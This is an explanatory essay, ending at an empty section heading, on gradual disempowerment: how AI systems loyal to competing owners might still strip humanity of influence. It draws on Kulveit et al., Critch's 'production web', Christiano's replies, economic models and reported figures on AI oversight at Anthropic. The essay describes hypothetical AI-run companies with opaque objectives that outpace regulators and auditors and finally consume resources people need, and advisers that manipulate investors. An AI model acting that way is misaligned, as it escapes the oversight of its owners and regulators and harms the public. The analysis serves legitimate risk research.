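# Gradual disempowerment in worlds where many competing AI systems each serve their human principals

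## The claim and the terms it needs

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose influence over its own future without any person or AI system seizing power. People would hand work and decisions to AI systems one step at a time, because the systems do the job better or for less money, until the economy, the culture and the state run without much human help and stop responding to human wishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., January 2025) introduced the name and gives the fullest statement of the idea.

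Research on catastrophic risk from AI has mostly dealt with the risk that people will misuse AI, for instance to make biological weapons, or that an AI system will pursue its own goals and turn on its makers. To prevent the second, researchers try to build AI that does what people ask. Suppose they succeed completely, so that every AI system does what the person or organisation behind it wants. Suppose also that many such people and organisations compete, and none of them can dictate to the others. How could people as a whole still lose control of that world?

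### Who the machines work for

A *power* is an actor strong enough to shape the world's course, such as a state, a company or a coalition that draws its strength from AI. *Polarity* is the number of independent powers in a world. A *singleton*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent challenges to itself. That agency could be a world government or a single AI system. A *multipolar world* has several powers, none of which can dictate to the rest.

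An AI system's *principal* is the person or institution whose wishes it is supposed to carry out. A system is *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its principal wants, even if it makes mistakes. A system that misreads a contract while trying to serve its principal is still intent-aligned, but one that hides a fault from its principal is not. A *human-aligned multipolar world* is a multipolar world in which each AI system is intent-aligned with its own principal.

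That label is more reassuring than it should be, because a principal can be a company, a ministry or an army. Suppose a supermarket chain's board asks its AI system to cut costs, and the system closes the shop in a small town. The system has done what its principal wanted, but the townspeople were never its principal, and neither, in any direct way, were the chain's employees or the people whose pension funds hold its shares. Intent alignment is a relation between one system and one principal, so even if every system does what its principal wants, the society may not serve the people who live in it.

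The gap remains even if every principal is decent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two people each own a shipping firm and like being able to understand and steer it. If both keep human managers, each owner values the outcome at 10. If only one hands management to AI, that owner takes customers from the rival and gets 12, while the rival gets 3. If both hand over, they split the market as before but no longer understand their own firms, and each gets 6. Each owner asks an honest AI adviser what to do. Handing over brings 12 instead of 10 if the rival keeps its managers, and 6 instead of 3 if the rival hands over. Both advisers therefore correctly recommend handing over, and both owners end up with 6 when they could have had 10. A binding agreement would prevent this, and good advisers might help them reach one, which is a serious reply to the whole argument. But someone would have to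 enforce the agreement, and intent alignment alone does not provide an enforcer.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues first claim that large societal systems, such as economies and governments, are currently "fairly aligned" with people. They mean that these systems mostly reward and produce things people want, though nothing guarantees that this will continue. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on their careers, acknowledges in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* that these systems also produce wars and pollution. It bases the claim on the long run, over which humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. This is a loose standard of alignment, but it is enough for the argument, which concerns what keeps the systems even this well aligned.

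The second claim is that two kinds of human control keep institutions serving people. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from being needed. A government that wants to wage war needs soldiers who will fight, clerks who will process the orders and workers whose wages it can tax. It has to keep those people alive, fairly healthy and not too angry, even if nobody in office cares about them and the next election is years away. This kind of control works without anyone deliberately exercising it. Kulveit and colleagues remark that people easily overlook it because no society has ever been without it. That also means nobody has seen a modern society lose it, and the closest comparison, a state that lives on oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes, is only partial.

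The third claim follows from this. If societal systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken and the systems may drift away from what people want. Implicit control then weakens almost by definition. Explicit control can weaken even if people keep voting and shopping as before, because votes count through the officials, judges and soldiers who act on the result, and purchases count in proportion to what the buyers can spend, which for most people depends on having work.

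The fourth claim is that where existing incentives reward outcomes that harm people, AI may obtain those rewards more effectively than humans do. 80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies that use AI to make ever more addictive content. A human editor who finds the product shabby may work slowly, leak a memo or quit. An AI system intent-aligned with the company won't resist in these ways unless the company wants it to. So an AI's obedience doesn't protect against this harm, and it may remove the unplanned check that human reluctance provided.

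The fifth claim answers the objection that people would notice their disempowerment and use the state to stop it. The economy, the state and culture depend on one another, so trouble in one spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people will have growing sums to spend on influencing lawmakers and public opinion, and friendlier laws will in turn make them richer. People who hope to protect their place in the economy through politics may find that these companies' money has already influenced politics.

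The sixth claim is the conclusion that if these systems drift from human wishes together, humans end up disempowered, which Kulveit and colleagues define as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They argue that this could become permanent and could even lead to extinction, and they class it as an existential catastrophe, meaning an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. This is the largest inference in the argument, because a system can drift some way from human wishes and then stop.

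### Richer and less important

In *relative disempowerment*, humans stay well off, or grow richer, while their share of influence falls. For example, imagine an economy in which people once controlled all of the output. If their incomes doubled while output grew twentyfold, with the rest going to machines and the firms that run them, people would control only a tenth of it.

*Absolute disempowerment* means that humans can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. For example, the residents of a farming district might lose their land and electricity because automated firms can always outbid them.

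If the first five claims hold, they make a strong case for relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment needs a further reason. Kulveit and colleagues argue that human flourishing uses a lot of land, energy and materials, and that people without influence cannot defend their claim to these resources. This shows how a comfortable population could lose everything, but not that it would. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems expertly running a society of happy people. But those people would depend on the benevolence lasting, and would have little to fall back on if it didn't.

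When most people lose influence but a small group of humans keeps it, the result is *power concentration*. The 2025 paper describes a broader loss that eventually reaches owners and officials as well. 80,000 Hours sketches how that could happen. The first companies and politicians to adopt AI gain from it, so their competitors copy them. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the systems had the better strategy. Officials discover that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. In this scenario, power concentration is a stage on the way to the broader loss, but the process could also stop there if the few who hold control take care to keep it.

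### What has to be true

The argument depends on machines that can replace and outdo people in almost every role, which for Kulveit and colleagues includes decision-making, art and even companionship as well as factory and office work. If machines could not do some large set of tasks, the people who did them would keep the leverage of being indispensable. The argument also depends on competition strong enough that those who resist handing roles over to machines lose their place to those who don't. Finally, it assumes that people in many countries fail for a long time to agree on limits.

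It does not need a rebellion. No AI system has to deceive its principal, want power for itself or conspire with other systems. Nor does the argument need a sudden jump in ability, since systems that improve by small steps would do, provided that the improvement does not stall before they can replace people. (Small steps can still come quickly. "Gradual" rules out a sudden break in the process and leaves its speed open.)

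Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that every AI system will be obedient, but they say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of the six researchers behind the paper, made the same point in an interview recorded in August 2025: humans could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully follow the goals of the people who operate them. He put the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. 80,000 Hours, which also takes the problem seriously, describes itself as very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. Perfect obedience is the hardest case for the claim. If people would lose their influence even then, better alignment of individual systems cannot be the whole remedy.

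### Where the idea came from

The part of the claim about competition is older than the part about AI. In *Meditations on Moloch*, published in July 2014, the blogger Scott Alexander described what he called multipolar traps, in which competitors can get ahead by giving up something they value (Alexander, 2014). Those who give it up prosper, and the rest must follow or drop out. In the end, everybody is in roughly the same position as before, but without the thing they valued. One of his examples is a garment maker who would like to pay his workers more but can't, because cheaper rivals would ruin him. Some of those rivals may want to pay more too. A trap like this is an *agent-agnostic process*, one that keeps its direction whichever actors carry out its steps. A kinder factory owner would still have to keep wages low or go out of business.

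Alexander extended this idea to automated business in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagined a car battery company that replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with machines, each time for sound commercial reasons. Then an algorithm-run fund buys the company, other automated firms become its customers, and no human purpose remains in the chain. He doubted that this would happen, because companies come into being to satisfy human demand, directly or indirectly, so a closed loop of firms serving only one another would have to form by accident. He also suspected that humans would always be the shareholders of last resort. But he could not rule out a gradual drift away from human demand. If a hundred layers of firms separated a mine from a human customer, and each was slightly misaligned with the next, the mine could end up serving nobody. He did not expect this future, because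 he thought superintelligent AI would arrive too abruptly for such an economy to develop first.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how humans could lose control gradually. He distinguished goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, from goals that people care about, such as fewer crimes. Machine learning is very good at pursuing the measurable kind. Christiano argued that as institutions rely on it, their measures diverge from their real purposes and human reasoning loses influence over where society is heading. There may be no moment at which everybody agrees that something has gone wrong. In this scenario, people do get richer for a while, and a state that tries to slow the process falls behind economically and militarily.

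Christiano's story closely resembles the 2025 paper's, but he was describing what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, and parts of his story depend on that failure. He pictures investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is affecting the world. If those advisers are AI systems and the investors are their principals, that cannot happen in a human-aligned multipolar world. A company that pursues measured profit at the public's expense can still exist there, since profit may be what its principal asked for. Kulveit and colleagues built on the parts of the story that can still happen when AI systems serve their principals.

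The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, published a version of their paper in July 2025 under a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. A position paper argues for a view, so its acceptance suggests that specialists found the argument worth debating but doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

The general press took up the idea later. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented it to a wide audience on 19 October 2026, and Futurism published *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (2026) a day later. Futurism quoted Kulveit's point that the process needs no "deliberate scheme", but much of its article was about personal dependence, such as students letting a chatbot think for them and an AI-planned hiking trip that left people stranded on a mountain.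 Such habits could contribute to the larger process, but they are a different problem, because a person who does all her own thinking still loses influence if no employer needs her work and no government needs her taxes.

The larger claim takes a different form in each of six cases: companies that automate their own management; an economy that no longer needs human labour; a state that no longer needs its citizens; a culture made mostly by machines; a society in which everyone has an *AI representative* (an AI system that advises, negotiates or acts for one person); and a contest between rival leaders who each have an obedient AI. All six can arise in a world with many powers and loyal AI systems. This is a problem for a common way of classifying futures, which starts with whether one power will rule or several will compete. If people can lose their influence under either arrangement, the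 number of powers may not be what they most want to know.

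## Companies that automate their own management

The most detailed story about companies comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He wanted to describe how AI could lead to human extinction without any single person, company or machine causing it. He called the network of firms in his story the *production web*.

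### The production web

In the story, AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and several technology companies use it to build management assistants. The software analyzes a company's cash flows, workflows and messages, infers how the staff get along, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff for them and even settle quarrels.

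Companies then face pressure to automate their management. In nearly every industry, they automate one layer after another, sometimes up to the chief executive, and those that keep people in charge begin to fall behind.

The automated companies negotiate faster and more inventively than the others, and they increasingly trade among themselves. Suppliers of materials, property firms, builders and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything, until the group can run without outside inputs. One member develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

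Regulators can't keep up with the companies. Banks run by humans are too slow for them, so the companies pay each other in digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace the payments. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. American competition law relies on the consumer welfare standard, which asks whether a company's conduct hurts consumers, so it is hard to bring a case against firms that keep lowering their prices. Even the board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

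Eventually everybody agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the factories for their basic needs, and the factories are well defended. The companies no longer have any reason to please people. They use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, which machines can do without.

Hardly anyone in this story has grounds for complaint until the end, because the former workers have their money and shoppers get low prices. That makes most of the story easy to imagine but the ending harder to explain, since companies that provided for people for years have to start acting without regard for whether those people live.

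### The same ending by other routes

Critch told the story in two versions. In 1a, software replaces managers and then engineers. In 1b, a coding assistant replaces engineers first, some firms use it to build negotiating software, and one of those firms later produces a program that does managers' work.

Version 1c gives human institutions a better chance, but it ends the same way as the other two versions. Some banks automate and keep up with the flow of payments. Regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend, why, and how society will benefit. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or become less important. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

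Critch uses the example of a group walking to a restaurant to show how robust an agent-agnostic process can be. Different people may lead at different moments, and if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that person alone.

A process this persistent usually has a *control loop*, a mechanism that corrects departures from its course. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room gets cold, whatever the cause. In the production web, competition is the control loop. A company that keeps slow human managers loses business to companies that don't, whatever its reasons for keeping them. If a regulator shuts down the leading maker of management software, its customers switch to another. Critch concluded that fixing or closing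 individual AI systems and companies would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure. He thought some such processes could be protective, such as one formed by companies competing to offer better ways of regulating AI.

But Critch wrote all three stories, so their shared ending doesn't show that the ending is robust. The argument depends on how strong the loop is, meaning how much a company loses by keeping people in charge, and how quickly.

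### Would a loyal company do this?

The production web differs from a world in which AI systems serve their principals because no owner had asked the companies to maximise production regardless of the consequences. Critch wrote that the companies could loosely be described as maximising production, but that their true objectives were "large and opaque networks of parameters". Parameters are the numbers inside an AI system that training adjusts. In this story, the systems had been trained to produce good business results in the early days of the software boom, and nobody knew exactly what objectives they ended up with.

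Christiano, whose own account of gradual loss of control appeared two years earlier, challenged this in the comments on the post. He asked why a company would pursue production for its own sake if its shareholders didn't want that. A company whose AI systems were loyal to the shareholders would also automate everything, join the same trade network and produce about as efficiently as it could, so he argued that neither automation nor efficiency explains the disaster. He asked Critch to identify the moment when a loyal company uses its resources against its shareholders. In his view, a loyal automated chief executive would tell the board where things were heading, and if food and oxygen ran short, machines that could secure electricity for factories could also work to keep their owners alive.

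Critch replied that he thought of alignment as a matter of degree. At first, he suggested, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, which keeps it close to what the board wants. Then the board notices that the meetings slow the company down, and it tells the system to act without them more and more often. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may prevent one. Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

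That calculation is a fair warning only if small errors accumulate uncorrected, and a system aligned with its owners has a reason to look for its errors. Christiano did not accept the rest of the argument either. He considered it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps the board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wants.

I think Christiano is right about the ending. A system that skips meetings on instruction and makes its best guess at the owners' wishes is still intent-aligned, even if its guesses get worse, but it stops being so if it takes a step it knows will help to kill the owners because nobody called a meeting. Critch's account of the boardroom still holds, though, because the board gave up its own oversight while the software was still honest with it, for reasons that made sense to each company separately.

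Critch's second reply was that he expected firms with no plan for their resources except to acquire more to outcompete firms that also spend on human purposes. Christiano answered with a rough calculation. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, the owner's wealth grows about 6,900-fold and the share falls by a little under a third. Looking after people is therefore cheap for a rich company. But Critch's boards were worried about what they would lose by waiting for people, which the calculation leaves out and neither man estimated.

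Another participant in the discussion pointed out that governments would have loyal AI advisers too. A few large powers control most of the world's economy, and they already regulate companies over far smaller dangers than extinction. With honest warnings from their AI systems, they would have the motive and the means to prevent it. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century, each gradually giving up control of its technology, at 10 per cent or more.

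### What is left when companies serve their owners

Take away the opaque objectives, and three parts of the story remain.

The first problem is harm to outsiders, such as the townspeople who lose their shop when a supermarket chain cuts costs. Societies handle such harm with courts, permits and inspectors, but those only work if the inspectors can follow what the company is doing, and in the production web they can't.

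Unchecked delegation also remains a risk. Owners can stop supervising a loyal system because supervision is slow, even if the system tells them truthfully what they are giving up. They could change their minds later, but that gets harder once the managers who understood the business have retired and the rest of the industry has sped up.

Finally, countries can still undercut each other's rules, as they do in version 1c. A government that wants investment has a reason to loosen its rules even if its AI systems are loyal. Christiano thought that this pressure would work very slowly and move far less wealth than ordinary taxes do. He may be right about wealth, but a rule that slows down decisions, such as requiring a person to sign off on every large contract, could drive companies away sooner than a moderate tax.

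Together these could cause most people, and to some extent the owners, to lose their say over what companies do. They aren't enough to cause human extinction. How bad the result would be also depends on who receives the profits, which is a question about the whole economy.

All of this assumes that competition punishes companies that hold back from automating, which one reader of Critch's post doubted. The reader objected that Critch takes for granted that much of the economy can and will make the most efficient change available, when large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automated ones. Early business results from AI support this doubt. Peter Krass, writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, cites a 2025 MIT report that found 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return on their investment in generative AI. That figure describes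 older and weaker systems, though, and companies that start slowly may still automate later. A water company with a local monopoly can keep its human managers for decades, but a software firm with twenty rivals probably can't. Inefficiency delays automation, which is valuable if governments use the extra time to act.

### Cheap work, expensive checking

Critch's boards lose track of their companies mostly because everything moves too fast. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) offer a more precise explanation in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of having a person verify that the machine did the right thing falls much more slowly, because verification depends on human time and experience. They call the difference between what machines can do and what people can afford to check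 the measurability gap, and they expect it to widen.

One way to sort work is by what it costs to automate and what it costs to check, which gives four zones. Some tasks, such as writing a few lines of code, are cheap to automate and affordable to check. People can judge the output of chatbots, image generators and coding tools in seconds, which helps explain why these caught on first. Other tasks are hard to automate but easy enough to check, and some can be neither automated nor checked. The dangerous zone holds tasks that machines can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check. A ten-year investment strategy might be one, since the surest way to test it is to wait ten years.

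A company can profit from using work it hasn't checked, even when this does more harm than good overall. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI system designs a chemical process worth 100 to a company. The design costs 1, and a thorough human check would cost 120. Without the check, there is a 5 per cent chance of an accident that does 3,000 in damage, of which the company would pay 200 and its neighbours would bear the rest. Going ahead unchecked earns the company 89 on average (100 − 1 − 10), while paying for the check would leave it with a loss of 21. Counting everyone's losses, the unchecked process does 51 more harm than good on average (100 − 1 − 150). An honest AI adviser serving owners who care only about profit would recommend going ahead unchecked, but would advise against it if the law made the company pay for all the damage.

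Catalini and colleagues call this kind of hidden harm a "Trojan Horse" externality. Output meets the measured targets but violates what people meant by them, and the damage builds up unnoticed. They say the result could be a "Hollow Economy", in which measured production soars while people's real benefit and control decline.

They also think that the supply of human checkers will shrink. Junior staff learn judgment by doing routine work, so a company that automates this work trains fewer of the experts it will later need. Existing experts, meanwhile, turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. Even the people who remain may check less carefully. According to EconoTimes's *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that users who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may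 stop paying attention.

Catalini and colleagues warn that having another AI system do the checking creates false confidence, because similar systems tend to share blind spots. The problem would be milder in a human-aligned multipolar world, where a loyal checker would report the faults it found and admit what it was unsure about. But it could still miss the same mistakes as the system it was checking, and the company's owners would still need a way to confirm that it was loyal, which they might not have.

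These results come from a theoretical model, not from measurements of the economy. Catalini and colleagues think people can avoid the bad outcome by investing in better tools for checking, training people with AI, and making companies liable for rare disasters. But the model gives Critch's story a cause that applies even when everyone's software works as intended.

### How far companies have gone

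Some of the best public figures on delegation come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. About 30,000 AI agents worked on the company's main internal platform at any one time. An automated screen checked each action beforehand and blocked roughly one in 47,000.

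Human attention can be spread thinly at such a company. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a second monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work each week, and that about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. The 26 per cent figure also came from Claude. One Claude model studied how the company carried out its tasks, and another rated how automated they were. Perhaps people would have reached the same figure, but the company used AI to measure its reliance on AI.

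Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Each engineer was adding more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, but progress sped up far less. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined the company for 11 weeks and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with AI assistance responsible for around 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. Outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent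 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The filing also contains something close to Critch's control loop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets it to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't, and that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic nevertheless notes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its chief executive has called for coordination on the pace of development, the kind of bargain that Critch's boards never reach. It would expect its figures to change if that coordination happened.

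Ordinary employers have moved more slowly than AI developers. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where these companies used generative AI, workers moved from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for example, now monitor a chatbot's conversations instead of talking to customers. The researchers found no consistent effect on the skills that workers needed. They also found that companies used the technology in very different ways and that employers kept a good deal of choice. These findings are hard to reconcile with a pressure so strong that every firm must make the same changes. However, according to MIT Sloan, the interviews ran from 2023 to 2025, so they came before the agents that Anthropic was using in 2026.

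These figures measure who does the work, and a company can hand over much of its work while its owners stay in charge. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep control indefinitely through a special class of share. Current systems also can't replace staff everywhere. When the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own real tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none met the standard it sets for employees. Evidence of lost control would have to come from a different kind of case, such as a board that tried to overrule its software and found that nobody still there knew how to run the company without it.

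## An economy that no longer needs human labour

Most people influence what an economy produces by spending money, which most of them earn by working. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas don't have to care about the drinker to provide it. They provide it because customers can pay, and customers can pay because somebody wants their labour too. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that about 60 per cent of US output went to pay for labour, a share that had barely changed in over a century, and that consumer spending was around 70 per cent of output.

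If machines did the work, the money that now goes to wages would go to whoever owned the machines, and companies would make what those owners wanted to buy. People without work would still want things, but a bakery can't stay in business by serving people who can't pay. They would also lose the power to strike or to refuse to work for a company they despise.

Earlier machines took over narrow jobs, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other jobs. Wages might fall if there were fewer and fewer jobs to move to.

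### Why wages could rise first

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the economic effects of moving to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computation a machine needs. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a lot. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain complexity and only people can do the rest, but that limit keeps rising. The tasks also complement each other, so having plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

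Automation then affects wages in two opposite ways. As machines take over tasks, the economy produces more, and the human work still needed to finish each product becomes more valuable. But people also crowd into the tasks that remain, which lowers what each of them can earn. Call the amount of capital K, the amount of labour L, and the fraction of tasks that machines can do Φ. A unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital as long as

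K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

The right-hand side grows without limit as Φ approaches 1. Once it equals the left-hand side, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everybody. Some people then do work that a machine could do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine would earn.

In one of their examples, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and the tasks are strong complements. Their formulas give these results, with output and the wage both starting at 1:

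| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage peaks when machines can do about 82 per cent of tasks and is back to its starting level by about 91 per cent. Near the peak, a worker judging by their pay would have good reason to think that automation was going well.

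This example holds capital fixed, which is one reason it isn't a forecast. People would build more machines, and the added capital can keep labour scarce for longer. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, which they simulate in four scenarios. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, automation is never complete and wages rise forever. If full automation arrives after 20 years or after 5, wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year case the collapse starts in year 3, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In the last scenario, AI quickly takes over a large block of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse there too, then recover once enough capital has built up.

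The 20-year and 5-year figures come from a guess that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, so the model is a better guide to the order of events than to their dates. Korinek and Suh also find that a shortage of inputs that nobody can produce, such as minerals, worsens the outlook for wages. Societies could improve that outlook by reserving enough jobs for people, perhaps those of judges and priests, even after machines could do them.

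The standard economic argument that people will always find some work rests on comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, it is still profitable to leave people the tasks where the machines' advantage is smallest. Duvenaud accepts this principle, but he expects companies to find people so slow and unreliable that dealing with them costs more than their work is worth.

The evidence so far is limited. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) call the economic effects of AI disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They also cite a 2025 study by Minniti and colleagues, which found that AI development lowers labour's share of income across European regions.

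Even a complete collapse of wages wouldn't by itself make humanity poorer. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household represents the whole population, owning all the capital and doing all the work. When its wages collapse, it still receives all the income from capital.

### If people own the machines

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, raises an objection to the 2025 paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that people will stop earning wages, but argues that those who own capital will earn a great deal from it. They won't need to understand the new economy to keep up with it, because their AI systems can invest for them. If machines earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to humans.

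If AI systems do earn wages, Davidson expects those wages to stay near subsistence, which for a machine is the cost of the computing power it runs on. Whenever AI workers earned more than that, somebody would build more of them, and competition would bring their pay back down, leaving them nothing to save. If they still earned more than they needed, governments could tax their income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

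Davidson also sees no reason why competition would favour machines that own property. An owner who wants to win can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check in, and still keep the proceeds. This is the unsupervised delegation that Critch feared, except that the profit goes to the owner. Davidson concludes that automation could concentrate economic power in a small group of humans, but he doesn't see how it would take that power from all humans.

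Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a related argument that if everybody has roughly equally good AI investment advisers, everybody earns the same return. The distribution of wealth then stays about where it was when AI took over the work, which is bad for people who owned nothing at that point.

Many people own little or no capital. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent held no stocks in 2022. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything, US incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and publicly traded stock well over 0.9. Housing makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and a cheap house doesn't earn more when robots improve.

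People with savings may still struggle to invest in the new wealth. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that index funds hold established companies, while most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones. These often need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the gains. A reply to Davidson on Kulveit's behalf added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. Anthropic has since filed for a stock market listing, but small investors who buy shares then will have missed its early growth. Trammell and Patel find that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

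Another participant in the discussion objected that the law keeps AI systems out of private companies at least as firmly as it keeps out ordinary people. That seems right. Such barriers move wealth towards well-connected humans, as Davidson had predicted.

Kulveit's own reply was that people own shares and land because the state's courts and police enforce their ownership, and that an owner who no longer earns wages depends more heavily on that enforcement. Davidson asked why, since wages also depend on the law. Someone answered on Kulveit's behalf that theft does limited damage to a person who can still work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

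Kulveit also argued that ownership can become a formality. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which he traces back to the king's customs collectors of the 13th century. Early kings had a say in what it collected and could spend the money, which today's king can't. Another commenter replied that kings didn't lose their power through a quiet drift, since Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. The tax authority therefore shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that owners would fail to notice they were losing power.

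### The English aristocracy

Duvenaud and Millidge both compare future human owners to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the land, then the main kind of capital, had political connections, and could see the factories being built. Yet they mostly had no part in the new wealth, as Duvenaud said in his 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin.

Millidge explains this through rents. A landlord knew what a wheat field would yield, so he could charge the tenant almost all of the surplus. He had no idea what a cotton mill on the same field would yield, and if he asked too much, the mill owner could go to another landlord. So the mill owner paid an ordinary rent and kept the rest.

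The analogy shows that a group can own most of the capital at the start of an economic revolution and a much smaller share at the end. It is a weaker guide to who takes that group's place, because the mill owner worked for himself, whereas a loyal AI system's profits belong to its principal. Millidge's argument explicitly assumes independent AI agents that build up their own capital, though he sees little direct commercial reason to build them. The remedy he proposes is AI that strictly follows human instructions. In a world that already has such AI, the old owners can still lose their share of capital to other people.

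Good advice would have helped the aristocrats too. A landowner who knew nothing about steam engines couldn't easily tell a sound railway scheme from a swindle, but an honest AI adviser could have told him, and could have suggested selling land to buy shares in a sound one. A few aristocrats managed without such an adviser. The Duke of Bridgewater, for example, made a fortune from a canal he opened in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester. His success also fits a commenter's remark on Millidge's post that the aristocracy was never a single class with one coherent interest, since a lord who invested in industry did well for himself while helping to make other lords less important.

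Duvenaud and Millidge disagree about how badly the aristocrats did. Duvenaud believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, though he added "as far as I understand". Millidge thinks many of their descendants live no worse than they would have without industry. Neither gives figures. On Millidge's account, the aristocracy is an example of relative disempowerment only. Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep some small rent forever.

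### Seventeen times richer and short of land

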